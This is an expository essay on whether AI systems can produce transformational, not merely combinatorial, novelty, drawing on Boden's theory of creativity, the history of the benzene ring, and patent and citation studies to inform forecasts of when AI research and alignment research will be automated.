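# Combinatorial and transformational novelty in forecasts of automated research

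## Automated research and the kinds of novelty

Automated research is research in which AI systems choose the questions, carry out the work and judge the results with little human help. Several companies are trying to build systems that can do this, beginning with research on AI itself, and forecasters are trying to predict when they will succeed. Some new ideas combine things people already knew, while others change the concepts or rules of a field. One reason to doubt the earlier predicted dates is that present systems may only be able to combine known things, and research may sometimes need new concepts.

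### What automation would cover

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes two stages toward automated research. In September 2026, the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions.

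OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort its research work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing them, and communicating the findings. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (models that act through many steps on their own) for every workday of human labor. But high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. So the work left to automate is largely deciding what to work on and designing ideas. One would also expect new concepts to come from these two phases, though an odd result in the analysis can prompt one too.

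Forecasts need to separate AI capabilities research from alignment research. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or do the same with less computing power. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment in this sense is about motives, so an aligned system could still be too stupid to succeed, or could faithfully help a scammer.

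Developers have long hoped to automate alignment research as well. OpenAI's former Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike, who co-led that team, describes the target in *Alignment is not solved* as a model as good as people at alignment research, which they trust more than themselves to do it well. OpenAI now argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher.

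That may hold for some alignment work and fail for the rest, because some of it is much easier to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods from what he calls "conceptual alignment research". He hopes that automating much of the checkable work will help with the conceptual part. Anthropic, another leading developer, makes a similar division. Public benchmarks exist for failures such as deception, but no comparable ones exist for getting a model to reveal what it knows, or for supervising a system on work that its supervisors cannot judge well.

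### Training and verifiers

Most of these systems are language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers a little after each batch of guesses, until it can reproduce a good deal of the writing's grammar, facts, code and styles of argument. Then they train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the adjustments make the moves in high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring is easiest when the task has a verifier, a procedure that checks reliably and with little effort whether an answer is right. A proof checker is a verifier for formal mathematics, and a good test suite is close to one for software.

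In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt points out that easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train a model on the task, and the trained model can keep testing and repairing its work until the tests pass. He treats the need for clever ideas as a separate dimension. A model can recover from any number of small mistakes by iterating, but iteration helps less when a task depends more on a good idea.

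### The forecasts

Published forecasts use different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the boldest odds. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) sees a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the same date at a little under 30%, almost double his previous estimate.

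The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Later in 2026 the project moved its dates slightly earlier, and a third member gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. These later forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

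One of the group's methods extrapolates *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, by assuming that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that *u* is 2 today, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that *u* will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Then *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The calculation doesn't depend on what kind of ideas research needs, which is reasonable for a forecast about coding. But the group also forecasts a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A shortage of new concepts might delay that milestone by years even if it hardly delayed the Automated Coder.

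*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* collects several forecasts of how much AI research could speed up. In a study by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts gave a 20% probability to a threefold acceleration of AI research and development by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. The research group Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one.

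None of these estimates separates capabilities from alignment, so the essay attempts to do so. Its question is which research areas will be first to make ten years of progress, measured at the present pace, in one year. The forecaster scored ten areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the quality of feedback, how much the work depends on insight rather than engineering, and how much a lack of computing power holds the area back. Capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. Agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work as an agent, scored highest at 7.35. Alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04, mostly because progress there is hard to verify and comes from insight. Better algorithms for the initial training of models also scored fairly low, at 5.37, because that work needs so much computing power.

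These scores average the forecaster's own ratings, based on about a week's thought, with ratings from language models, and the forecaster asks readers to take them lightly. One reader objected that all five capabilities areas belong to the current way of building AI, and that the list leaves out work like the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The forecaster agreed that the ranking would matter much less if progress came from a new paradigm.

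### Boden's three kinds

The usual vocabulary for this disagreement comes from Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist. She defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and held that people arrive at such ideas in three ways.

*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Writers on AI more often call its product combinatorial novelty and the process recombination. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) gives the example of cartoonists who drew Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London and a known newt keeper, with a newt's crest and tail. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives a scientific example, William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. To count as creative, the combination needs some intelligible link between the ideas that people find illuminating, or at least funny.

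*Exploratory* creativity takes place inside a conceptual space, the set of ideas that a field's current concepts and rules allow. A street artist who draws new portraits every day in an established style is exploring such a space, and so is a chemist who identifies a molecule that accepted theory permitted but nobody had found. Boden compares this to turning off the motorway onto a small road that the driver had never noticed, though it was on the map.

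*Transformational* creativity changes the rules that determine which ideas are possible. Someone who rebuilds the limerick, with its fixed meter and rhymes, in blank verse changes the rules that made it a limerick. Boden's scientific example is benzene. As long as chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, a ring was not a possible answer. Friedrich von Kekulé replaced the string with a closed curve and opened up aromatic chemistry, which other chemists spent many years exploring.

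Boden admits that the line between exploration and transformation is blurred, since any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. She prefers to count small tweaks as exploration and to judge case by case whether a change is fundamental. Later writers have proposed formal definitions.

She also separates two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve has had a P-creative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first. A research field gains little from a rediscovery, so a forecaster mainly cares about H-creativity. Rediscoveries could still help show what a model can do, if one could be sure that the idea was new to the model. That is hard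 to establish when its training data includes so much of what people have written.

In 2009 Boden thought combination would be the hardest kind of novelty for machines. A computer could generate new pairings endlessly, but it lacked the knowledge that lets a person see which ones are worth keeping. Transformation was easy in one respect, because programs could already change their own rules at random, but it was hard to tell which results were any good. Language models have since acquired much of the knowledge that computers lacked, which helps explain why people now treat combination as a strength of machines. Judging results is still difficult in fields without a verifier.

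### The argument for a late date

The case for later dates has two premises about AI systems and one about research:

1. Language models produce mainly combinatorial novelty.
2. This will remain true over the period of the forecast.
3. Some research needs transformational novelty.
4. Therefore the automation of that research will come late.

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) state a version of premise 1 in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey of methods for generating research ideas with language models. They conclude that current methods tend to stay at the combinatorial or exploratory level, with transformational creativity "still elusive". They mostly assign each method to one of Boden's kinds by how it works, and they call these assignments conceptual, so the survey states the premise more than it tests it. The survey also puts exploratory novelty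 within the models' reach, which the argument can accept because it only requires transformational novelty to stay out of reach.

The conclusion applies only to the research identified in premise 3, so it could hold for alignment theory but not for most capabilities work. The word "mainly" also allows for occasional transformational ideas. A system that produced one in ten thousand attempts might be enough for a field that had an easy way to recognize it. People could also keep supplying the new concepts while machines did everything else, which might speed up research a great deal without ever fully automating it.

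One way to resist the argument is to deny premise 1 and hold that models already do more than recombine. The mathematical results of 2026 are the obvious evidence for this. Another is to accept that premise 1 describes present models but deny that it will stay true. Clark thinks that if scaling trends continue, models may become creative enough to stand in for human researchers in finding new directions. Shahhosseini and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that training a model to predict text piece by piece, or the network design itself, may structurally limit its creativity.

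The remaining reply accepts both premises about the models but holds that enough recombination substitutes for transformation. Clark comes close to this when he asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or more like Lego. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but may not need to in order to automate its own development. Researchers occasionally have a paradigm-shifting idea, such as the transformer, but mostly they take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, and fix it. He accepts that progress without new insights would be slower.

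This reply contains two claims. Clark argues directly for the first, that AI research seldom needs a new concept. His essay gives much less support for the second, that a large volume of recombination can substitute for a new concept where a field does need one. Defending that claim would require showing how a chemist who only rearranged strings of carbon atoms could have gained the benefits of the ring. Clark does say what would change his mind. In a closing passage that ForkLog quotes, he gives full automation a 30% chance for 2027 and adds that if it has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current paradigm probably has some deficiency that only human invention can repair.

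To use the argument, a forecaster first needs a way to tell which kind of novelty a result shows, because nobody can test premise 1 without one. The forecaster then asks how much progress human science made through recombination, which gives some idea of how much a system that recombined ideas tirelessly could do. Next, the forecaster reviews what models have produced in research proposals, mathematics and the natural sciences, and judges whether the pattern will last. After that, the forecaster estimates how much conceptual change capabilities research and alignment research each need, puts the answers into a timeline model, and checks the resulting dates against how earlier forecasts turned out.

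## How to decide which kind of novelty a result shows

Boden's categories depend on what counts as a field's conceptual space, and she described such spaces loosely. Dartnall (2005), in *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, a review of her main book, complained that the notion was hard to define even after a close reading. Boden (1994), in *Précis of The creative mind*, had already accepted that the more clearly someone can define a space, the better they can identify the creative ideas in it. Several researchers have since tried to define these spaces.

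### Wiggins's framework

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, describes a creative system with four main components:

- *U*, the universe of all possible ideas, complete or incomplete, including an empty idea from which a search can start.
- *R*, the rules that determine which members of *U* belong to the field. The ideas that *R* admits make up the conceptual space, *C*.
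- *T*, the technique by which a particular person or program moves from the ideas it has to new ones.
- *E*, the standards for judging whether an idea is any good.

*C* has to leave out part of *U*. Otherwise exploration could reach every possible idea, and nobody would ever need to transform anything.

Wiggins separates *R* and *T*, which Boden had treated as one, because *R* belongs to the field and *T* to the individual. An expert organist and a beginning student may both know the rules for harmonizing a melody in the style of Bach, but only the organist can do it at sight. If the student's technique improves, the student can produce harmonizations that the rules always allowed. Wiggins calls this a transformation of *T*, whereas Boden's transformational creativity is a transformation of *R*. He adds that an outside observer often could not tell the two apart.

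Language models make this confusion likely. A model that has read more of the literature than any person, and can make thousands of attempts, has an unusual *T*. It could reach a result far from anything humans had found without changing any of the field's rules. The importance of a result doesn't show which kind of novelty it has, either. Wiggins points out that a change to *R* may add only one dull idea to *C*, while a search inside *C* may turn up something valuable that was extremely hard to find.

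Wiggins then shows that transformation is itself a kind of exploration. People write rules in some language, so any set of rules is one of the texts that language allows. Those texts form a second universe, one level up, which a searcher can explore with a technique and standards, as on the level below. A new set of rules passes if it allows at least one new idea that is valuable by the old standards *E*. With benzene, he says, chemists changed the rule about which shapes a molecule could have, but they still judged a proposed structure by whether it explained the chemical data.

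The framework treats transformation as a search over sets of rules, so it does not rule out transformation by a machine that searches well. The difficulty is the amount of searching required. To find out whether a candidate set of rules is any good, the searcher has to explore the space it opens up, so testing each set may require a whole search. Wiggins requires the creator to be in some sense aware of the rules, and he calls a lucky accident serendipity instead. A forecaster can drop that condition, because a field gains the new concept either way.

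### Ideas as a graph of dependencies

Wiggins's framework doesn't measure the size of a rule change. Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) propose a way to do so in *Transformational Creativity in Science*. They represent a field's rules as nodes in a graph without loops, where each rule is linked to the ones it presupposes. The rules that presuppose nothing are the axioms. A node's "transformative potential" is the number of other nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

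The node with the greatest potential is provably always an axiom. If it were a rule that is not an axiom, it would presuppose at least one other node. That other node would have at least one more dependent than the rule, because the rule and everything that depends on it would also depend on that node. This contradicts the assumption that the rule has the greatest potential. The result follows almost directly from the definitions and applies only to the top of the ranking. An axiom with two dependents still ranks below an ordinary rule with twenty.

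Relativity shows how a change spreads through such a graph. Newtonian physics treated time and space as absolute, and its formula for momentum, *p* = *mv*, depended on that assumption. Once Einstein required the laws of physics to take the same form for all observers in uniform motion, and the speed of light *c* to be constant, the formula had to become *p* = *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which is nearly equal to *mv* at low speeds. Similarly, in geometry, altering Euclid's postulate about parallel lines changes the rule that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

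The count gives a forecaster a way to separate a tweak from a fundamental change, which Boden had left to case-by-case judgment. But Schapiro and colleagues work it out only for changes to an existing node, and leave adding and removing nodes to later work. A new concept has no dependents when it is introduced, so the count would miss it at first, even if a whole field later depends on it. Schapiro and colleagues also say the theory may best suit formal subjects such as mathematics and computer science. In other subjects, two experts might draw quite different graphs of the same field.

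### The objection that everything is recombination

Both definitions assume that one can tell a change of rules from a new arrangement of old parts. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, argues that all scientific creativity is combinatorial. He cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who analyzed 100 major discoveries and 100 inventions and found a combination in every one. Simonton includes discoveries that Boden would call transformational, such as special relativity. Thagard (1997) had already counted "sound wave", "bacterial infection" and "natural selection" among the creative combinations of science. If they are right, a system that only recombines could in principle arrive at relativity, which would undermine the argument for a late date.

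The strength of the objection depends on the size of the parts. *Hamlet* is a combination of words, but Dartnall observes that this description doesn't explain why the play is original or why it moves people. The description also doesn't help predict when a machine could write it. A program could try all 499,500 pairs of a thousand concepts, but no program could try all of the roughly 10^1290 possible 300-word pages drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Anyone who cuts ideas into small enough pieces can call every discovery a recombination, but they can't infer from this how long the search would take.

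The objection is stronger when it concerns process, because combining two ideas can produce a concept that neither contained. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) describes "conceptual blending", in which a thinker uses some structure from each of two ideas to build a third with its own properties, and links this ability to the formation of new concepts. Natural selection is an example. Darwin took the idea of selection from animal breeding and applied it where there was no breeder. The resulting idea changed the rules of biology by letting biologists explain adaptation in a way they could not before.

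So one cannot infer the kind of result from the kind of process that produced it. Franceschelli and Musolesi make this inference in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. They argue that a language model samples from a statistical picture of human language, so it can fill gaps in a conceptual space but cannot transform it. That follows only if no combination of what is in the picture could change the rules of the space, and the history of science suggests that some combinations can. The first premise of the argument for a late date therefore has to be about what models produce, and showing that they work by recombination is not enough to establish it.

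Taken to its limit, the objection would imply that nobody ever acquires a new concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued something close to this. If concepts are built from definitions and all learning consists of testing hypotheses, then a learner must already have a concept to state the hypothesis that contains it. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, reply that some learning changes the features by which a learner compares things. Items that once looked unrelated then look similar, and a new concept can form around that similarity.

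Whatever distinction remains between combinatorial and transformational novelty is always relative to a starting point. In *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) model a learner who meets examples one at a time and, after each, proposes rules to cover them. An example is transformative if it makes the learner change the rules, so the same example may transform one learner's space but not another's. They conclude that, in real cases, one can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration only by specifying when the exploration began. Treating gravity as curved spacetime would have changed the rules of physics in 1900 but followed them in 1920. Boden similarly wrote, in a passage Dartnall quotes, that to call an idea creative in the strong sense, "one must identify the generative principles with respect to which it is impossible".

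Espírito Santo and colleagues also give a reason to classify results rather than the systems that produce them. In their story, a customer in a record shop names songs from a genre the assistant has never heard of, and the assistant keeps revising his idea of it. However many songs he suggests in return, she cannot be certain he has the genre exactly right, because many different sets of rules fit any finite list. People who study a model's outputs likewise cannot be certain which rules the model has learned.

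### Four questions

Once a forecaster has fixed a vocabulary and a date, four questions help to sort a result:

1. Were all the ingredients already in the literature?
2. Could someone have stated the result in the old vocabulary?
3. Did it require dropping a rule that the field accepted?
4. Do experts have to learn new concepts in order to use it?

A result is a candidate for transformational novelty if the old vocabulary could not express it or if it broke an accepted rule. The case is stronger if experts must also learn new concepts. If none of these conditions holds, the result is combinatorial if it links separate ideas and exploratory if it lay within one field's existing possibilities. Some results will give mixed answers, and it is better to report the mixture than to force a label.

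Knowing that a result's ingredients already existed is not very informative by itself, since Thagard found older parts in everything he examined. Hindsight also affects this judgment, because once people know a result, they can usually find something in the literature that resembles each step. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, trace the crucial ideas of an AI-generated counterexample to earlier mathematicians "at least in retrospect". The blog post *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* reports that language models' arguments that look clever at first often turn out to have precedents, and adds that a good deal of human mathematics also combines existing knowledge and techniques. Finding that an ingredient did not already exist is more informative, though that ingredient may be only a new measurement.

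The question about vocabulary needs care in mathematics, where one can in principle write everything in old words by replacing each new term with its definition. The practical test is whether an expert at the chosen date could have stated the result at a reasonable length without first defining something new. This test applies separately to a theorem and its proof. Fermat could state his Last Theorem in the seventeenth century, but Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s uses concepts that Fermat did not have.

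To show that a result dropped a rule, a reviewer has to show that the field held it as a rule and not just a habit, because giving up a habit changes only *T*. One check is whether a referee would have called an idea that broke it malformed or only found the idea surprising. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which turns Boden's three kinds into procedures for language models, distinguishes rules that a solver may change from task requirements that have to stay. For example, a chemist may give up an assumption about shape but still has to explain the data.

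Whether experts need new concepts is easiest to observe, but only after enough time has passed to see whether new terms appear in textbooks and later papers. For a result published last month, it is often too early to tell. Difficulty can also mislead, because a very long proof may take experts a year to read without teaching them any new concepts.

### The benzene ring

Boden and Wiggins both use Kekulé's benzene ring as a standard case of transformation. The historian Alan Rocke's fuller account of the episode in *It Began with a Daydream* (2015) makes the case less clear.

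In 1858 Kekulé and Archibald Couper independently proposed that molecules have a structure in which each kind of atom forms a fixed number of bonds, four for carbon and one for hydrogen. Benzene has six atoms of each. A chemist could draw more than 200 structures for it that followed those rules, so the problem was to find one that the evidence supported. Kekulé also knew of earlier papers that described rings. Couper had proposed two ring compounds in 1858, and in 1861 Joseph Loschmidt had considered a structure for benzene made of four small fused rings.

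The evidence was also an obstacle. In 1861 and 1862 chemists believed that benzene came in two forms, and that a similar compound existed with only five carbon atoms. A simple ring of six carbons would have contradicted both claims, but work in 1863 and 1864 showed that they were wrong. By then benzene appeared to have one form, replacing one hydrogen atom also appeared to give one form, and replacing two generally appeared to give three. A six-membered ring accounts for this, because the two replaced atoms can be neighbors, separated by one position, or opposite each other. Kekulé published the ring in 1865, drawing it as an open chain in his existing notation, with arrows to show that the ends were joined.

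The four questions get different answers depending on which vocabulary one holds him to:

| Question | Bonding rules of 1858 | Practice of describing molecules as open chains |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients in the literature? | Yes | Yes |
| Old vocabulary enough? | Yes, the ring is one of the 200-odd structures | No, the drawing needed an extra sign to join the ends |
| Accepted rule dropped? | No | Yes, that a chain has two free ends |
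| New concepts for experts? | Few, and most leading chemists adopted the theory at once | Some, such as a ring nucleus with side chains |
| Kind of novelty | Exploratory | Transformational |

For 1865, the left-hand column seems better supported. Chemists had already published ring structures, contrary to Boden's account, so the open chain looks more like a habit than a rule. The main change between 1862 and 1865 was in the data. Two weeks before the theory was presented, Kekulé told a friend that "the good parts are not new, and the new parts not good". According to Rocke, he was the first to build a serious empirical argument for one particular structure.

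Boden's case is stronger if the transformation is dated to 1872 rather than to 1865, when Kekulé proposed the benzene ring. The 1865 ring had alternating single and double bonds, but its double bonds did not behave like those in other compounds. It also implied that replacing the atoms attached to two neighboring carbons should give slightly different compounds depending on whether a single or a double bond joined those carbons, whereas the chemical evidence seemed to point to complete symmetry. In 1872 Kekulé suggested that the single and double bonds rapidly change places. This meant giving up the assumption that a molecule has one fixed arrangement of bonds, which is a much better candidate for an accepted rule than the assumption that chains are open.

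The benzene ring led to a great deal of new chemistry, whichever kind of novelty it was. By the early twentieth century, the large majority of known chemical substances were aromatic, and many of them were useful dyes and drugs. If the ring was an exploratory discovery, then exploration can open up a field on a scale that people tend to associate with new concepts.

### What to record

Public claims about AI and novelty usually don't state their starting point. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay from August 2026, argues that AI systems recombine existing ideas well but have not developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. That may have been a fair summary at the time, but anyone checking it a year later would have to guess the essay's standard for a new framework.

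A forecaster can avoid this by writing down the vocabulary, preferably by naming a textbook or survey that predates the result and listing the rules it treats as fixed. Choosing the vocabulary before reading the result is even better, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick one that gives the verdict they want. The record should include the dates of both the vocabulary and the judgment, since the answer about new concepts may change as a field absorbs a result.

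The record should also include who judged the result, what they are expert in, and whether they knew that it came from an AI system. Shahhosseini and colleagues warn that assessment of machine-generated scientific ideas stays vague and subjective without standard measures. Citation-based measures don't need judges, but they show which papers people cite rather than which rules have changed.

Judges should answer separately before they discuss anything, and the forecaster should correct their agreement for chance. Suppose that two judges each examine 50 results and each call five of them transformational, with no overlap between their choices. They agree on 40 results, or 80% of the total, but on none of the transformational cases, which are the ones the forecaster cares about. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed 82% of the time on average.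 Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

It helps to keep the answers to all four questions as well as the final label. Two judges could accept every fact in Rocke's history and still disagree about benzene, because one compares the result with chemists' bonding rules and the other with their habits. This disagreement should disappear once both use the same vocabulary. If it persists, the forecaster is uncertain about the result itself and should include both verdicts in the forecast.

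## How much of human science comes from recombination

Expert judges could answer the four questions for a few hundred past discoveries, but not for millions of papers and patents. A forecaster who wants a base rate (the share of past results that needed each kind of novelty) has to rely on cruder statistics. These are easier to interpret with an economic model of how recombination could sustain progress for a long time and what would limit it.

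### The cost of testing combinations

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding at an agricultural station, where existing varieties are crossed to make new ones. Each of *n* ideas can pair with *n* − 1 others, but *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Increasing the stock of ideas tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, therefore increases the number of pairs about a hundredfold, from 4,950 to 499,500.

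Each useful pair also becomes an idea that can enter new pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay about Weitzman's model, supposes that 1% of pairs are useful. The first 100 ideas then yield 49 more, and those 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61. By the sixth round there are 153 million pairs to test. At a million dollars each, testing them would cost about seven times the output of the US economy in 2020. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is less the supply of potential ideas than the capacity to turn them into something usable.

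Cheap AI labor would raise that capacity. Suppose a field can test 5,000 pairs a year. It can test every pair of 100 ideas in a year, but with 1,000 ideas it needs a century. If AI let the field run a hundred times as many tests, it could test every pair of 1,000 ideas in a year, and it would find useful pairs a hundred times faster as long as the same fraction of pairs was useful. But with 10,000 ideas, it would again need a century. In general, multiplying capacity by *k* multiplies the number of ideas whose pairs a field can fully test in a given time by only about √*k*.

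This calculation assumes that labor is the whole cost of a test. If 40% of the cost is computing time, laboratory materials or payments to patients, free labor makes tests only 2.5 times cheaper. Labor is most of the cost of checking an idea in pure mathematics and a much smaller part of the cost of a clinical trial.

Choosing what to test matters even more when combinations can have more than two parts. A set of 266 ideas has about 10^80 possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, therefore doubt that AI could keep up with the growing number of combinations forever, though they expect it to help researchers find and use more of what others already know. In another model that the essay describes, by the economist Charles Jones, the quality of combinations follows a bell curve. Someone starting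 from nothing needs two tries on average to find an improvement, while someone whose best result is already five standard deviations above the mean needs more than three million.

Jones still gets steady growth, but only because the researchers in the model can sort through combinations at no cost and then spend money on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described something similar in his own experience, where useless combinations hardly ever came to mind. An AI system that generated combinations quickly but had poor research taste (skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing) would lose much of the benefit of its speed.

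None of these models can supply a base rate, because they assume that new ideas are combinations of old ones. A base rate has to come from records of actual research.

### New parts and new combinations

US patents are a convenient record of recombination because examiners label what is new in each invention with one or more technology codes. One code, for example, stands for the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring and testing. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) treats these codes as the parts of inventions and examines patents from 1790 to 2010. About 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and the rest reused an existing one, a split that stayed nearly constant for two centuries.

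New codes accumulated as fast as patents until about 1870, then slowed sharply. By the late nineteenth century, inventors had supplied about 150,000 of the roughly 161,000 codes now in the system. The roughly seven million patents since then have added about 11,000, or fewer than two new codes per thousand patents.

This figure probably understates how often new technologies appear. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to every earlier patent that fits, so a technology they recognized in 1980 may enter the record with a date of 1880. Some recent technologies may also not have a code yet. Still, these problems could not easily close the gap between two in a thousand and 60%.

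Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky sorted patents into four sources of novelty and also found that original technologies played a very limited role. But they found that reuse of existing capabilities had been rising and had recently overtaken recombination, whereas Youn and colleagues found a constant ratio between the two. Lobo and Strumsky worked on both studies, so the difference probably comes from how each study sorted patents. Reuse is closer to Boden's exploratory novelty than to her combinational novelty, since an inventor who refines a known combination is searching within it.

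Drugs allow a cleaner count of recombination because chemists agree on what the parts are. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) breaks down patented anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and 13% contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had. The proportion with new groups fell over time. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups brought a larger rise in the company's share price and received more citations from later patents, so a simple count understates their importance.

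Teng also fitted an economic model to these data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero, because new functional groups become harder to find. With recombination, growth continues even as new groups become rare, so a system that only recombined could keep a mature field like this one growing for a long time. But a new functional group isn't necessarily a new concept. Existing chemical theory already allowed these groups, so most of the 13% would count as exploratory judged against a chemistry textbook of the time.

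### Unusual combinations in papers

Scientific papers have no official codes, so researchers use the reference list to estimate what a paper combines. Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. For every pair of references in a paper, they recorded the two journals. They then compared how often each pair of journals occurred in that year's papers with how often it would occur by chance.

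To estimate how often each pair of journals would occur by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the citation links between papers while preserving the number of citations each paper gave and received, and their spread over time. The score for a pair is *z* = (observed count − average shuffled count)/standard deviation of the shuffled counts. It is positive when the pair is more common than expected by chance and negative when it is rarer. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a score of 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

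By this measure, science is very conventional. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median score above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. In about 41% of papers, at least a tenth of the pairs scored below zero, meaning they were rarer than expected by chance.

Papers that mixed the two were the most likely to be highly cited. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. Papers with both an unusually conventional median and some rare pairs became hits 9.11% of the time, compared with 5.82% for papers that were only conventional, 5.33% for those that only had rare pairs, and 2.05% for those with neither. Only 6.7% of papers had both. These are correlations, and citations measure attention more directly than they measure progress, but the pattern held in different decades and across most fields.

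In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) used a model that can treat all of a paper's keywords, or all of the journals it cites, as one combination. They measured how improbable these combinations were in tens of millions of papers and patents. Those with more improbable combinations were more likely to be in the top 10% by citations. In an earlier version, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), they reported that the model predicted much better when it used whole combinations instead of sets of pairs.

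They also found that most of the surprising successes came from scientists in one field who solved a problem in a distant field. Fewer came from people with interdisciplinary careers or from mixed teams. This is encouraging for AI systems that recombine existing ideas. A physicist may never come across a puzzle in cell biology, but a language model has usually read a good deal about both subjects. It would still have to notice that a method from one fits a problem in the other.

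Scientists tend to recognize unusual work late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied papers that combine existing knowledge in new ways, which make up 11% of papers according to the NBER's summary of the study. In a post for LSE, they report that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited for the first three years, and more likely from the fourth year onward. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain an advantage. The highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose Impact Factor, a measure of average citations, was 18% lower. A forecaster who judged the AI-generated papers of 2026 by their citations in 2028 would probably underrate the novel ones.

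### The disruption index

The measures so far look at what went into a paper. The disruption index, or CD index, instead looks at what later researchers cite. It sorts later works into three groups:

- *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

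The index is CD = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*), which runs from −1 to 1. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A high value suggests the paper replaced the work it built on. For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix of DNA, biologists had little reason to keep citing Linus Pauling's mistaken triple helix.

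*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, reports that the average value of the index five years after publication fell across fields for both papers and patents. The fall was steepest in the early decades, and for patents it seemed to level off between 2000 and 2005. Other indicators also showed a decline. The 2021 paper is a preprint of an article that *Nature* published in 2023.

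Holst and colleagues argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing data produced much of this decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing them, so *B* and *R* are both zero. The index is then *F*/*F*, which equals 1 once anyone cites the paper. Holst and colleagues found that most works with a score of exactly 1 had no recorded references, and that such works became less common as databases improved.

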